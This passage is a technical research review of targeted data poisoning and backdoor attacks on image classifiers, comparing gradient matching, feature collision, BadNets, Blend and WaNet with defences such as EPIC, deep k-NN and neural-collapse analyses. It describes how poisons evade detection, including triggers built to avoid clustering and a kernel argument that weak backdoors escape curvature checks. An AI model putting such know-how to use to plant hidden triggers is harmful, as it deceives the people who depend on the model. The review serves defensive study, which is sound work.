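Feature collision is one way to match the gradients. In the final layer, the gradient for the weights of class $k$ is $(q_k-y_k)\,f(x)$, where $q_k$ is the probability the network gives to the class, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Two inputs with the same representation and the same label therefore have the same gradient in this layer. When the other layers also train, the gradients of their weights also count towards the match, so poisons can be effective without having the same representation as the test image in the penultimate layer.

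Only some poisons seem to make the attack work. Yang and colleagues call a set of poisons effective if the attack works with only those poisons and fails when only they are removed. They tested combinations of 500 poisons to find the smallest such set. Against a network trained from scratch, they used gradient matching, which tries to align the poisons' gradient directly with the gradient that would make the network misclassify the chosen image. About 40 of the poisons (8%) were effective. Against a frozen extractor, they used Bullseye Polytope, a version of the polytope attack that puts the chosen image near the centre of the polytope, and about 90% were effective. Their explanation is that a poison for a frozen network has to match only the final layer's gradient, while a poison for full training has to match a gradient with as many entries as the network has weights. Small pixel changes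 can achieve the full match for only a few base images.

In PCA plots of feature space from different stages of training, Yang and colleagues found effective poisons in the target class, in the source class and at the boundary between the two. Discarding the images with the lowest confidence or the highest loss removed many clean images and missed many effective poisons. Their gradients set the effective poisons apart. These gradients became more like the chosen image's as training went on but remained unlike one another, perhaps because each poison started from a different picture. The ineffective poisons had gradients more like one another's and formed larger groups.

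Yang and colleagues used this to build a defence called EPIC, which repeatedly drops training images with isolated gradients. It reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, but also lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points.

When Han and colleagues repeated the test with their own poisons, the attack again mostly failed, with success falling from 75–100% to 5–10%. But EPIC had discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images and only about 60 of the 500 poisons, so it removed fewer poisons than random selection would have. Those 60 may well have included the few that the attack depended on. The networks also lost about seven percentage points of accuracy, and the change in training could have weakened the attack by itself.

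### Some images move much more easily than others

The attack succeeded on 70% of outlying airplanes and 53% of random ones, an early sign that success depends on which image is targeted. Huang and colleagues targeted 20 airplane images with poisoned frog images and found that success varied more between individual targets than between pairs of classes.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied this on a larger scale. They used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 airplane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials for each pairing of image and class. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack always worked for 59% of the pairings and worked less than 40% of the time for 17%.

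To predict which images are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and counted how often, over all epochs, each test image was classified correctly. With a frozen extractor, feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the most stably classified images and 28.4% of the least stable ones. The clean networks classified all of these images correctly at the end of training, so existing errors were not counted as successful attacks.

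A network's final confidence in an image did not reliably predict how easy the image was to attack. Shafahi and colleagues had picked their outliers by low confidence, but Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplane images that clean networks classified with more than 99.8% confidence on average. Gradient matching succeeded on 47% of the group that had been stable throughout training and 91% of the other group. High confidence therefore does not protect an image, although low confidence may make it easier to attack.

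Stability is also a limited predictor of whether an attack succeeds. In a random sample of 200 airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, the relationship did not hold consistently. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks there had not learned the classes well enough for their training histories to be informative.

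### Checking a training image's neighbours

Feature collision places a poison among images of another class, such as a frog among airplanes, and a defender can look for this mismatch. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) compute the representation of every training image, find its $k$ nearest neighbours, and discard the image if its label is not the most common one among them. If there are $n$ poisons close together, $k$ should be more than $2n$ so that clean images outnumber poisons among the neighbours. The defender doesn't know $n$, so Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the number of images in a class.

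The method caught 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons while discarding 0.6% of the clean images. It also caught all 510 convex-polytope poisons while discarding 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded afterwards. A simpler rule, which discards the images farthest from their class centroid, caught only about half of the feature-collision poisons.

These results depend on which network the representations come from. For the collision test, Peri and colleagues used a network trained only on clean data, and its representations of the poisons were still where the attacker had put them. In the plots of Shafahi and colleagues, training on a poisoned frog moved it back among the frogs, where its neighbours would share its label. The same check would probably miss many poisons if it used a network already trained on them.

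Whether the check works also depends on the attack. Peri and colleagues warn that it may fail if the poisons don't cluster near the source class. Huang and colleagues expected this problem with MetaPoison, since its poisons were not among the source class to begin with.

The later tests used gradient matching, which does not depend on collisions in feature space either. Yang and colleagues found that deep k-NN reduced the attack's success rate only from 25% to 21%. Han and colleagues got a more puzzling result, which the table below shows with their figures for feature collision. Each row is an average over 20 trials with 500 poisons.

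| Attack | Pixel limit | Success without defence | Poisons found by deep k-NN | Success with deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, frozen extractor | 8 | 15% | 34 | 0% |
| Feature collision, frozen extractor | 16 | 25% | 85 | 10% |
| Feature collision, frozen extractor | 22 | 35% | 115 | 10% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 8 | 75% | 19 | 10% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 16 | 95% | 39 | 10% |
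| Gradient matching, from scratch | 22 | 100% | 56 | 5% |

Deep k-NN found few poisons of either kind. For feature collision, both the attack's success and the number of poisons found rose with the pixel limit. This may be because tight limits keep many poisons from reaching the chosen image in feature space, which makes them less harmful and harder to detect.

For gradient matching, the method found at most 56 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack almost stopped working. The method may have caught the few effective ones. But at the lowest limit it removed only about 205 images, or 0.4% of the training set, and the network's accuracy still fell from 94.9% to 89.7%, a larger drop than removing so few images should cause. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, roughly four to seven points, under all five defences that Han and colleagues compared in these gradient-matching runs. The defended networks'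 training therefore probably differed from the undefended runs in some other way, which may have weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect, which is the more reliable estimate because accuracy fell by less than one point in their test.

The poisons that deep k-NN misses can still resemble one another. Han and colleagues trained a separate feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and used it to compare each training image with 20 images known to be clean and two known to be poisoned. They removed any training image that was more similar, on a weighted average, to the poisoned images than to the clean ones. This found at least 480 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons on average, but 40% or more of the removed images were clean. The method needs those two confirmed poisons, and Han and colleagues have not tested it against an attacker who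 tries to make the poisons less alike.

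## How do representations move when the attack uses a trigger?

An attack on one image only requires training to move one representation, but a backdoor has to work on every image that carries the trigger, including dogs, ships and trucks that have little else in common. Researchers have mostly tracked this movement in the poisoned training samples. Those samples are a fair guide to how triggered inputs move in a dirty-label attack, but not in a clean-label attack.

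### Measuring what a representation retains

The t-SNE maps in which poisoned samples cluster differently from one attack to the next come from a larger study by Liu and colleagues, who examined 120 epochs of training. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on 4,000 images of each digit from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They tested BadNets, Blend, WaNet and the label-consistent attack, as well as Adap-Blend and FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. Adap-Blend, a variant of Blend from *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), is designed to stop poisoned samples from forming their own cluster.

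The target class was always class 0. Liu and colleagues did not use data augmentation, which normally varies the training images from epoch to epoch by randomly cropping and flipping them.

Their main tool is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;T)=\sum_{x,t}p(x,t)\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

Here $X$ is the input image and $T$ its representation in the last hidden layer, so $I(X;T)$ measures how well the image can be identified from its representation alone. In an ordinary network, two different images almost always give slightly different vectors, so the representation identifies the image exactly. For $n$ images, $I(X;T)$ therefore stays at $\log n$ throughout training, which makes it useless as a measure. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the network's activations, both in training and when measuring, so that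 images with close representations become impossible to tell apart.

Within a class, $I(X;T)$ roughly measures how many distinguishable groups the representations form. For a class of 1,000 images, it is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), if every image remains distinguishable despite the noise. If the images collapse into eight tight groups of equal size, it is $\log 8$, or about 2.1 nats. If they collapse to a single point, it is zero.

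The second quantity, $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$, measures how much the representation reveals about the probabilities the network outputs. The true label would not work here because it is the same for every image in a class, so there would be nothing to reveal. It is safer to read $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ as a measure of how much the predictions vary with the representation. Liu and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of confident predictions, but if a network gave every image in a class the same confident answer, its output would not vary and $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ would be zero.

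Neither quantity can be calculated directly for images, so Liu and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate them. They checked the estimator on simpler cases, such as how much information an image carries about whether it contains the Blend trigger. It estimated 0.321 nats, and the maximum possible is 0.325. However, a yes-or-no variable is a much easier case than a 512-dimensional representation. When they halved the noise, the absolute values rose but the patterns stayed the same, so the comparisons between attacks are more reliable than the absolute values.

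They divide training into four phases. In early learning, $I(X;T)$ rises quickly as the network learns features. The transition phase comes near the peak. During compression, $I(X;T)$ falls as the network discards details that don't help with classification. It settles in final convergence.

### How the attacks differ

The table summarises what happened to the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The poisoning rate was 10%, except in the label-consistent attack, which poisoned 25% of the target class.

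| Attack | Early position on the t-SNE map | Late position on the t-SNE map | Final $I(X;T)$ | Final $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Distinct cluster | Distinct cluster, split into smaller ones | Above clean classes | Similar to clean samples |
| Blend | Distinct, compact cluster | Small, detached cluster | Close to zero | Low |
| WaNet | Mixed with clean samples | Loose separate group | Higher than Blend | Below clean samples |
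| Label-consistent | Scattered among clean clusters | Merged with the target class | Below clean samples | Slightly below clean samples |

Liu and colleagues attribute the BadNets pattern to the two kinds of information in each poisoned image. The network learns the patch within the first few epochs, and the poisoned samples form a cluster. But the patch covers only a corner, and the network continues to encode the ship or dog in the rest of the picture. Since the poisoned samples come from every class, they vary more than the members of any one class, which would explain their high $I(X;T)$. The smaller clusters would then be the original classes reappearing inside the poisoned group. This is plausible, but t-SNE can exaggerate such divisions. Colouring the poisoned points by original class would be a simple test.

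Blend's pattern covers the whole image and weakens the picture underneath. By the end of training, $I(X;T)$ for these samples was almost zero, so the network gave them all nearly the same representation. This confirms what the small cluster on the map suggested.

WaNet's slight warping leaves the image's content intact, and the network at first treated warped ships much like other ships. The poisoned samples separated only during compression. Liu and colleagues ran WaNet as pure data poisoning, so the result may not apply to the original attack.

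The label-consistent attack is harder to interpret because the study's two explanations don't fit together well. Liu and colleagues suggest that $I(X;T)$ is low because the network comes to rely on the patch and discards the rest of the picture. They also suggest that the samples merge on the map because these samples take on features of several classes, but that should raise $I(X;T)$. If only the patch remained, the samples would more likely form a detached cluster like Blend's.

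*DRL-CLBA* (2026) reports an intermediate outcome for another clean-label attack, this one on speech classifiers. On a t-SNE map, the poisoned recordings form a cluster that largely overlaps the target class but is slightly offset from it. Some clean recordings of that class also shift towards the poisoned ones.

The patterns depend on the network as well as the attack. Results on SVHN were similar to those on CIFAR-10, but in VGG16 the $I(X;T)$ of BadNets samples was closer to that of clean samples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents t-SNE maps of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. BadNets samples are fairly isolated when the network was first trained on ImageNet, but highly entangled with clean samples when it started from random weights. This entanglement is the opposite of the BadNets cluster that Liu and colleagues report.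 They describe no such pretraining, so it can't account for their cluster, but differences in augmentation or in the epoch plotted might.

### Fewer poisoned samples

Liu and colleagues also ran the attacks at lower rates, poisoning 1% of the training set for the dirty-label attacks and 10% of the target class for the label-consistent one. On CIFAR-10, both come to 500 images. At these rates, the target class as a whole ended training with almost the same $I(X;T)$ as any other class, largely because only about a tenth of the images with that label were poisoned and the clean ones diluted their effect.

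The poisoned samples still behaved unusually. Their $I(X;T)$ quickly fell almost to zero under Blend and WaNet, while their $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ dropped under BadNets and the label-consistent attack. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ to lower confidence, arguing that 500 images from many classes are too few for the network to tie their varied content to one label.

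A value of $I(X;T)$ near zero means the poisoned samples have become almost indistinguishable from one another. They could still be far from the clean members of the class, and a tight group may even be easier to separate than a loose one. The study's t-SNE maps cover only the higher rates, so they can't show whether the clusters remain at 1%.

### Is BadNets well integrated?

Liu and colleagues combine their measurements into a stealth score, on which a lower value means a stealthier attack. At several epochs $e$ across the four phases, they take the absolute difference $\Delta$ between class 0 and the average of the clean classes. They do this for three sets of images $k$ (the clean members of class 0, the poisoned ones, and both together) and average the results:

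$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{2\,|\mathcal E|\,|\mathcal K|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K}\Big(\Delta^{(e,k)}_{I(X;T)}+\Delta^{(e,k)}_{I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})}\Big)$$

BadNets did surprisingly well, even though its patch is conspicuous. The paper concludes that the network integrates the attack "seamlessly", more so than attacks with barely visible triggers. But the paper's maps show BadNets samples in a separate cluster from the early epochs to the end of training.

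| Attack | $I(X;T)$ part, CIFAR-10, higher rate | $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ part, same setting | Score, same setting | Score, CIFAR-10, lower rate | Score, SVHN, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| WaNet | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Blend | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | – | – |
| Label-consistent | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
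| FTrojan | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.55 | – | – |

BadNets has the lowest score in only one of the three settings. In the other two, the label-consistent attack scores slightly lower, but it uses a different poisoning rate, so the comparison is uncertain. In the setting where BadNets scores lowest, its lead comes entirely from the part of the score that measures predictions. On $I(X;T)$, the part that relates to clustering, it is level with Blend and behind WaNet. On SVHN, its $I(X;T)$ part is 0.59, the worst of the four attacks tested there.

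The score and the maps can disagree because mutual information doesn't depend on position. Suppose the clean members of a class form eight equal, distinguishable groups, and the poisoned samples form another eight. Each set has an $I(X;T)$ of 2.1 nats, even if all the poisoned samples move a hundred units away, so this measure doesn't distinguish the poisoned set from the clean one.

Only the set that combines clean and poisoned images can register a gap between them, and it does so weakly. If $B$ records whether an image is poisoned, then

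$$I(X;T)=I(B;T)+I(X;T\mid B),\qquad I(B;T)\le\log 2 .$$

The last term is the average information within the two groups. The gap between the groups affects only $I(B;T)$, which can't exceed 0.69 nats however wide the gap is.

An attack can also score badly for reasons other than separation. Blend's samples have almost no internal variety, so they would differ from an ordinary class on $I(X;T)$ even if they sat in the middle of the clean samples. Adap-Blend is designed to reduce separation, yet it scores worse than plain Blend, so either it failed to reduce separation in this experiment or the score doesn't measure separation.

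So BadNets samples may well vary about as much as the samples in an ordinary class, at least in their predictions, while lying elsewhere in feature space. The score is evidence of how normal the information in the target class looks during training, but it doesn't show that the poisoned samples lie among the clean ones in feature space.

### How quickly the network learns the poison

The early clusters suggest that the network learns some triggers before it has learned much else. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) had already found this in the training loss, which is low when the network confidently predicts a sample's given label. They tested nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. For all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and for six, the average loss on poisoned samples was close to zero after two epochs. This loss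 fell faster for more successful attacks.

In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues later found that the network usually learned poisoned samples faster than clean ones, especially with higher poisoning rates and stronger triggers. BadNets was an exception. The network learned its poisoned samples more slowly than clean ones, although the attack ended up highly successful. Wu and colleagues think that augmentation disrupts the small patch. This could explain the conflict with Li and colleagues, who trained without augmentation. Liu and colleagues also trained without it, so the BadNets cluster that formed rapidly in their maps may appear later, or form differently, under ordinary training.

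Wu and colleagues also examined why the network learns the Blend attack's poisoned samples quickly. For each weight, they compared the gradient's average across samples with its variation from sample to sample. The gradients of poisoned samples agreed with one another far more than those of clean samples, especially in early epochs, and were also larger. Poisoned samples all pull the weights towards the same label, whereas clean samples pull them towards ten different labels. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the gradients still agreed, but there were too few poisoned samples to dominate training.

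Zhu and colleagues tested which part of a network picks up the trigger. They added a two-layer shortcut from the input to the classifier of a small convolutional network and averaged the predictions of the two branches. In the first epochs of training, under five different attacks, the shortcut had the higher attack success rate and the main branch had the higher accuracy on clean images.

Zhu and colleagues then plotted the features of BadNets samples after a single epoch. In the shortcut, most poisoned samples formed a tight cluster while clean ones were scattered. In the main branch, clean samples clustered by class, and poisoned ones were dispersed, often near their true classes. An ordinary network has no separate route for the trigger, so its layers have to encode the trigger and the object together. They note that complex triggers are harder for the shortcut to capture early, which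 fits WaNet's late separation.

Networks learn poisoned samples faster only on average, so learning speed doesn't reliably identify individual samples. Li and colleagues found that some poisoned samples still had a high loss in the early epochs, and that many clean samples had a low loss after about 20 epochs. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) also found clean samples with losses as low as those of poisoned ones at the end of training.

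The poisoning rate also affects how well this kind of detection works. Wu and colleagues used the method of Li and colleagues to pick out 500 suspiciously easy samples under a label-consistent attack. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. If these rates refer to the whole training set, as they do elsewhere in BackdoorBench, then poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 means poisoning every image in the target class. The class would then have no clean examples left, which would strongly push the network to learn the trigger quickly.

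A low loss also doesn't show whether a sample's representation lies among those of the clean samples in its class or apart from them, because the final layer can assign the same label in either case.

### The same images without labels

To find out what makes poisoned samples cluster, Huang, Li and colleagues trained networks on the same poisoned images with and without labels (*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, 2022). For training without labels, they used SimCLR, a self-supervised method that makes two randomly altered copies of each image. It then trains the network to represent the two copies similarly and other images differently.

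After training with labels, the poisoned samples formed a separate cluster on the t-SNE map for both BadNets and the label-consistent attack. After training without labels, they lay close to the clean images of their true class. With BadNets, a ship with the patch stayed among the ships. In the label-consistent attack, the true class is also the target class, so the poisoned samples were just no longer separate from the rest of that class.

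The supervised result for the label-consistent attack contradicts the merging that Liu and colleagues saw, although the attack seems to have worked in both studies. Liu and colleagues used a different version of the attack, with a trigger in all four corners and a different limit on the adversarial changes. The noise in their network might also have blurred a small gap. It is therefore still unclear whether label-consistent samples stand apart.

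Huang and colleagues then tested whether the self-supervised features could support a backdoor. They froze the feature extractor and trained only the remaining layers, using all the labels, including the poisoned ones.

| Attack | Success with ordinary training | Success with frozen self-supervised features |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 5% |
| Blend | 98% | 12% |
| WaNet | 99% | 9% |
| Label-consistent | 99% | 6% |

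If a ship with the patch has almost the same representation as other ships, a simple classifier on top can't easily give it a different label. But clean accuracy also fell, from about 94% to 82%. A frozen extractor made feature collision easier because the attacker knew the extractor and could adjust each poisoned image to suit it, whereas a fixed trigger isn't adjusted in this way. Seddik and Seddik (2026) similarly found in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy* that networks with frozen features need a stronger trigger than networks that learn their features, at every poisoning rate they tested.

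But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. SimCLR also alters its training images heavily, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this damages the trigger. Either removing the labels or damaging the trigger could have prevented the cluster.

Zhao and Wressnegger removed the poisoned images from a CIFAR-10 training set that had been poisoned with a Blend attack, then trained a ResNet-18 on the remaining images and their labels. When given the removed images, the network placed them with their true classes. Neither labelled training alone nor the faint pattern in the images therefore makes them cluster, and the network has to learn from images that pair the pattern with the target label.

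*NT-ML* (2025) changes the labels used in training instead. In a network backdoored with BadNets, the poisoned images formed a cluster far from the clean ones, and they stayed there when the same training continued for more epochs. When the network was instead trained for the same number of extra epochs using non-target labels, the cluster dispersed and some of the images moved towards their true classes. The equal training time makes it more likely that the labels caused the difference.

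A wrong label is a very effective way to make triggered images cluster, but an attacker may not always need labels. Huang and colleagues tried to design a trigger that would make poisoned images cluster under self-supervised training, and allowed it to cover the entire image. Against their full defence, which includes further training after the self-supervised stage, the attack succeeded only 1% of the time. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes an attack on networks that sort images into groups without any labels. Adding the trigger to an image moves its representation towards a region that the network associates with the trigger, so unrelated images end up in the same group.

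## Why do poisoned inputs join the target class yet often stay a separate group?

Most directions in feature space don't affect the final layer's output, so poisoned samples can join the target class without mixing with its clean members. Whether they mix depends on how training shapes their representations, and researchers have two accounts of this. Under neural collapse, the representations of all training samples with the same label converge on one point, so poisoned and clean samples should merge. Under the shortcut account, the network learns the trigger as a strong, separate feature, so poisoned samples keep a component that clean ones lack.

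### What the loss fixes and what it leaves free

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, $L=-\log q_y$, where $q_y$ is the probability the network gives to the sample's label. The negative gradient with respect to the representation shows which way the loss pulls a sample:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}=w_y-\sum_k q_k\,w_k .$$

An image of a ship with a trigger might be labeled "bird". While the network still assigns "ship" a probability near 100%, the pull is about $w_{\text{bird}}-w_{\text{ship}}$, which moves the representation straight across the boundary between the two classes. The pull weakens as the probability of "bird" rises. At 99% for "bird" and 1% for "ship", it is about a hundredth as strong as it was at the start.

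The loss on the stamped ship pulls its representation only along combinations of differences between the final layer's weight vectors, so it has no direct effect in directions that layer doesn't use. If the stamped ship differs from real birds in those directions, the difference can remain.

Training can still reduce the separation between poisoned inputs and the rest of the target class. All samples pass through the same layers, so a weight change that helps classify one sample also shifts the representations of others. Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which tends to remove activity that doesn't help with classification.

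### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho reported neural collapse in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network fits every training label, and it has four parts. The representations in each class converge on their class mean. The class means become equally far from the overall mean, with equal angles between them. The final layer's weight vectors line up with the class means. The network comes to assign each input to the class whose mean is nearest its representation.

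The convergence within classes is what matters most for poisoned samples. The usual measure of it is

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of samples around their own class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse gives zero.

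Much of the theory of neural collapse treats each sample's representation as a free variable that the optimiser can place anywhere. A simple version shows why this leads to merging. With the final layer held fixed and a small penalty on the length of each representation, training solves

$$\min_{f_i}\;L(Wf_i+b,\,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f_i\|^2$$

for each sample $i$. This problem has a single solution, and the sample enters it only through its label $y_i$. A stamped ship labelled "bird" therefore gets exactly the same representation as a real bird. Any component in a direction the final layer doesn't use disappears too, because it adds to the penalty without reducing the loss.

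The weakness of this argument is that it leaves out the image. A real network has to compute $f_i$ from pixels, using the same weights for every image. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) points out that the simplified model can't capture any effect of the input data. In a poisoned training set, the poisoned inputs differ from the clean ones by design.

### Do triggers weaken the collapse?

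In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained on clean and poisoned data. They expected poisoning to disturb the symmetry between classes, since a trigger sends inputs from every class to one class. They report that collapse was weaker by at least one measure in every poisoned network. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In every row, zero means full collapse.

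| Measure | CIFAR-100: clean, 1%, 5% poisoned | GTSRB: clean, 5%, 10%, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes (NC1) | 0.89, 0.92, 0.88 | 0.16, 1.35, 2.25, 5.06 |
| Unequal lengths of the final layer's weight vectors | 0.009, 0.017, 0.053 | 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Mismatch between weight vectors and class means | 0.017, 0.018, 0.025 | 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.24 |
| Disagreement with the nearest class mean | 0, 0, 0.0001 | 0, 0.02, 0.07, 0.17 |

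The symmetry of the final layer weakened on both datasets, but the spread within classes grew clearly only on GTSRB. Gu, Javidi and colleagues also describe a significant effect on CIFAR-100, but the figures in their table barely change. They found no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Poisoned and clean samples may still have been separate on CIFAR-10, because NC1 includes only the spread along directions in which the class means differ. A gap between them at right angles to those directions affects NC1 only to the extent that the poisoned samples shift the mean of the target class.

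The large effects on GTSRB are not clear evidence of a separate poisoned group either, because the last measure in the table gives all 43 classes equal weight. The target class can add at most 1/43, or about 0.02, so at 10% and 20% poisoning, most of the disagreement must come from the other classes, which contain only clean images.

Unequal class sizes could also explain some of the lost symmetry, since they can disturb it without any trigger. Poisoning 10% of the images in the other nine CIFAR-10 classes nearly doubles the size of the target class and shrinks each of the others by a tenth. A useful control would be a clean network whose target class has been enlarged by the same amount with ordinary images.

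Gu, Javidi and colleagues also tested an attacker who fixes the final layer in a perfectly symmetric arrangement before training. The attack still succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary BadNets attack, so a symmetric final layer does not prevent a backdoor. The researchers take the lower figure as support for the idea that backdoors and neural collapse are incompatible.

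### Groups that survive inside a collapsed class

Poisoned samples can stay separate even when a class has collapsed by the usual measures. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found a similar separation in ordinary images. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels. The representations collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes and were still there after 1,000 epochs.

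To measure how much of the original structure remained, they split each of the five clusters in two without using the original labels. A linear classifier trained on the resulting ten groups reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a network trained with all ten labels. They found the groups with t-SNE, which can exaggerate clusters, but exaggeration alone wouldn't make the groups match labels the network wasn't trained on.

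Poisoned samples can collapse into the target class and still form a separate group because collapse and separation concern different scales. Suppose the centres of two classes are 10 units apart. Inside the target class, the poisoned and clean samples form groups 0.1 units apart, and members of the same group are about 0.01 apart. The poisoned samples have moved 99% of the way to the target class, but the silhouette score of the two groups is about 0.9, which indicates sharp separation.

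A dirty-label backdoor creates a similar mixed class, with real birds and stamped images of everything else under one label. The same effect could explain the smaller clusters within the BadNets group in Liu and colleagues' maps. In a clean-label backdoor, every image under the label shows a bird, so only the trigger and any other pixel changes can keep the poisoned images separate from the clean ones.

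How separate the groups stay also depends on how different the images are. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained a network on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, each containing five of the original classes. Within one category, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the researchers grouped classes at random instead, the classes inside each group were much easier to tell apart.

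They also proved, for a network with one hidden layer, that two well-separated clusters of inputs can keep distinct representations when they share a label. The proof covers artificial data with far more dimensions than samples. In their experiments, the effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. They did not test poisoned data, so applying their results to backdoors is an inference.

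### The trigger as a shortcut

The difference between poisoned and clean samples can also come from the trigger itself. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the trigger as adding a shift to the representation:

$$f(x_{\text{trig}})=f(x)+d_x .$$

A backdoored network assigns the target label to everything in a certain region of feature space, and the trigger shifts inputs into that region. Other image changes that cause a similar shift can have the same effect, so one backdoor may respond to several triggers.

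The attack depends only on the part of $d_x$ that changes the class scores. For example, a unit in the penultimate layer might have a value of 5 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If the weight from this unit to "bird" is 2, the trigger adds 10 to the "bird" score. Real birds have a 0 on this unit and get their high score from other units. The network gives poisoned inputs and real birds the same label, but they differ by 5 on this unit. The two groups would merge only if earlier layers turned the trigger into the same pattern of activity that a real bird produces.

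The side branch that Zhu and colleagues added to a network learned the trigger first, but without further measures the main network learned it too. When they removed the side branch after training, five attacks still succeeded 91% of the time on average. Adding loss terms that pushed the side branch and the main network to learn different things cut that average to 0.5%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most about 1.5 percentage points. So the main network can classify clean images without the trigger feature, but ordinary training doesn't confine the feature to the simplest route through the network.

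### Granziol's kernel model

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, uses neural collapse in an argument that some backdoors are very hard to detect. The mathematics concerns kernel ridge regression, which scores a new input by its similarity to the training inputs:

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

Here $k$ measures similarity, $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, $y$ contains the numeric labels, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method penalizes large coefficients. Granziol treats this as an exact model of very wide neural networks.

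Suppose the attacker adds $m$ poisoned samples that are nearly identical, all at a point $\zeta$ and all with the label $y_t$. By symmetry they share one coefficient, $a$. If the clean samples have a negligible effect there, the equation for each poisoned sample is $k_\zeta\,m\,a+c\,a=y_t$, with $k_\zeta=k(\zeta,\zeta)$ and $c=n\lambda$. Solving for $a$ and adding up the $m$ coefficients gives $y_t\,S$, where

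$$S=\frac{m}{c+k_\zeta m}$$

is the poison gain. With $k_\zeta=1$ and $c=10$, one poisoned sample gives a gain of 0.09, ten give 0.5, and a hundred give 0.91. The gain grows almost in proportion to $m$ at first and then levels off.

A triggered test input $x_0$ has similarity $k_0=k(x_0,\zeta)$ to the poisoned samples, so they change its score by

$$\Delta g(x_0)=k_0\,y_t\,S .$$

Granziol then asks whether the attack leaves a trace in the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. For the squared loss, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is

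$$\nabla_x^2L=\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}+(g-y)\,\nabla^2 g .$$

The first term bends the loss in only one direction, by an amount $\|\nabla g\|^2$. This is the curvature spike, and a defender could look for the trigger in its direction. If the poisoned samples dominate at $x_0$, its size is

$$\|\nabla g(x_0)\|^2=\frac{\|\nabla_x k(x_0,\zeta)\|^2}{k_0^2}\,\big(\Delta g(x_0)\big)^2 .$$

Adding enough poisoned samples to double the effect on the score therefore makes the spike four times as large. A weak attack produces a disproportionately small spike, so the attack can start to work before the spike stands out from ordinary curvature.

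For the kernel $k(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, the fraction in front equals $r^2/\ell^4$, where $r$ is the distance from the triggered input to the poisoned samples and $\ell$ is the length scale over which similarity fades. The table gives the results for $\ell=1$, $S=1$ and a label of 1.

| Distance $r$ | Effect on the score | Curvature spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
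| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

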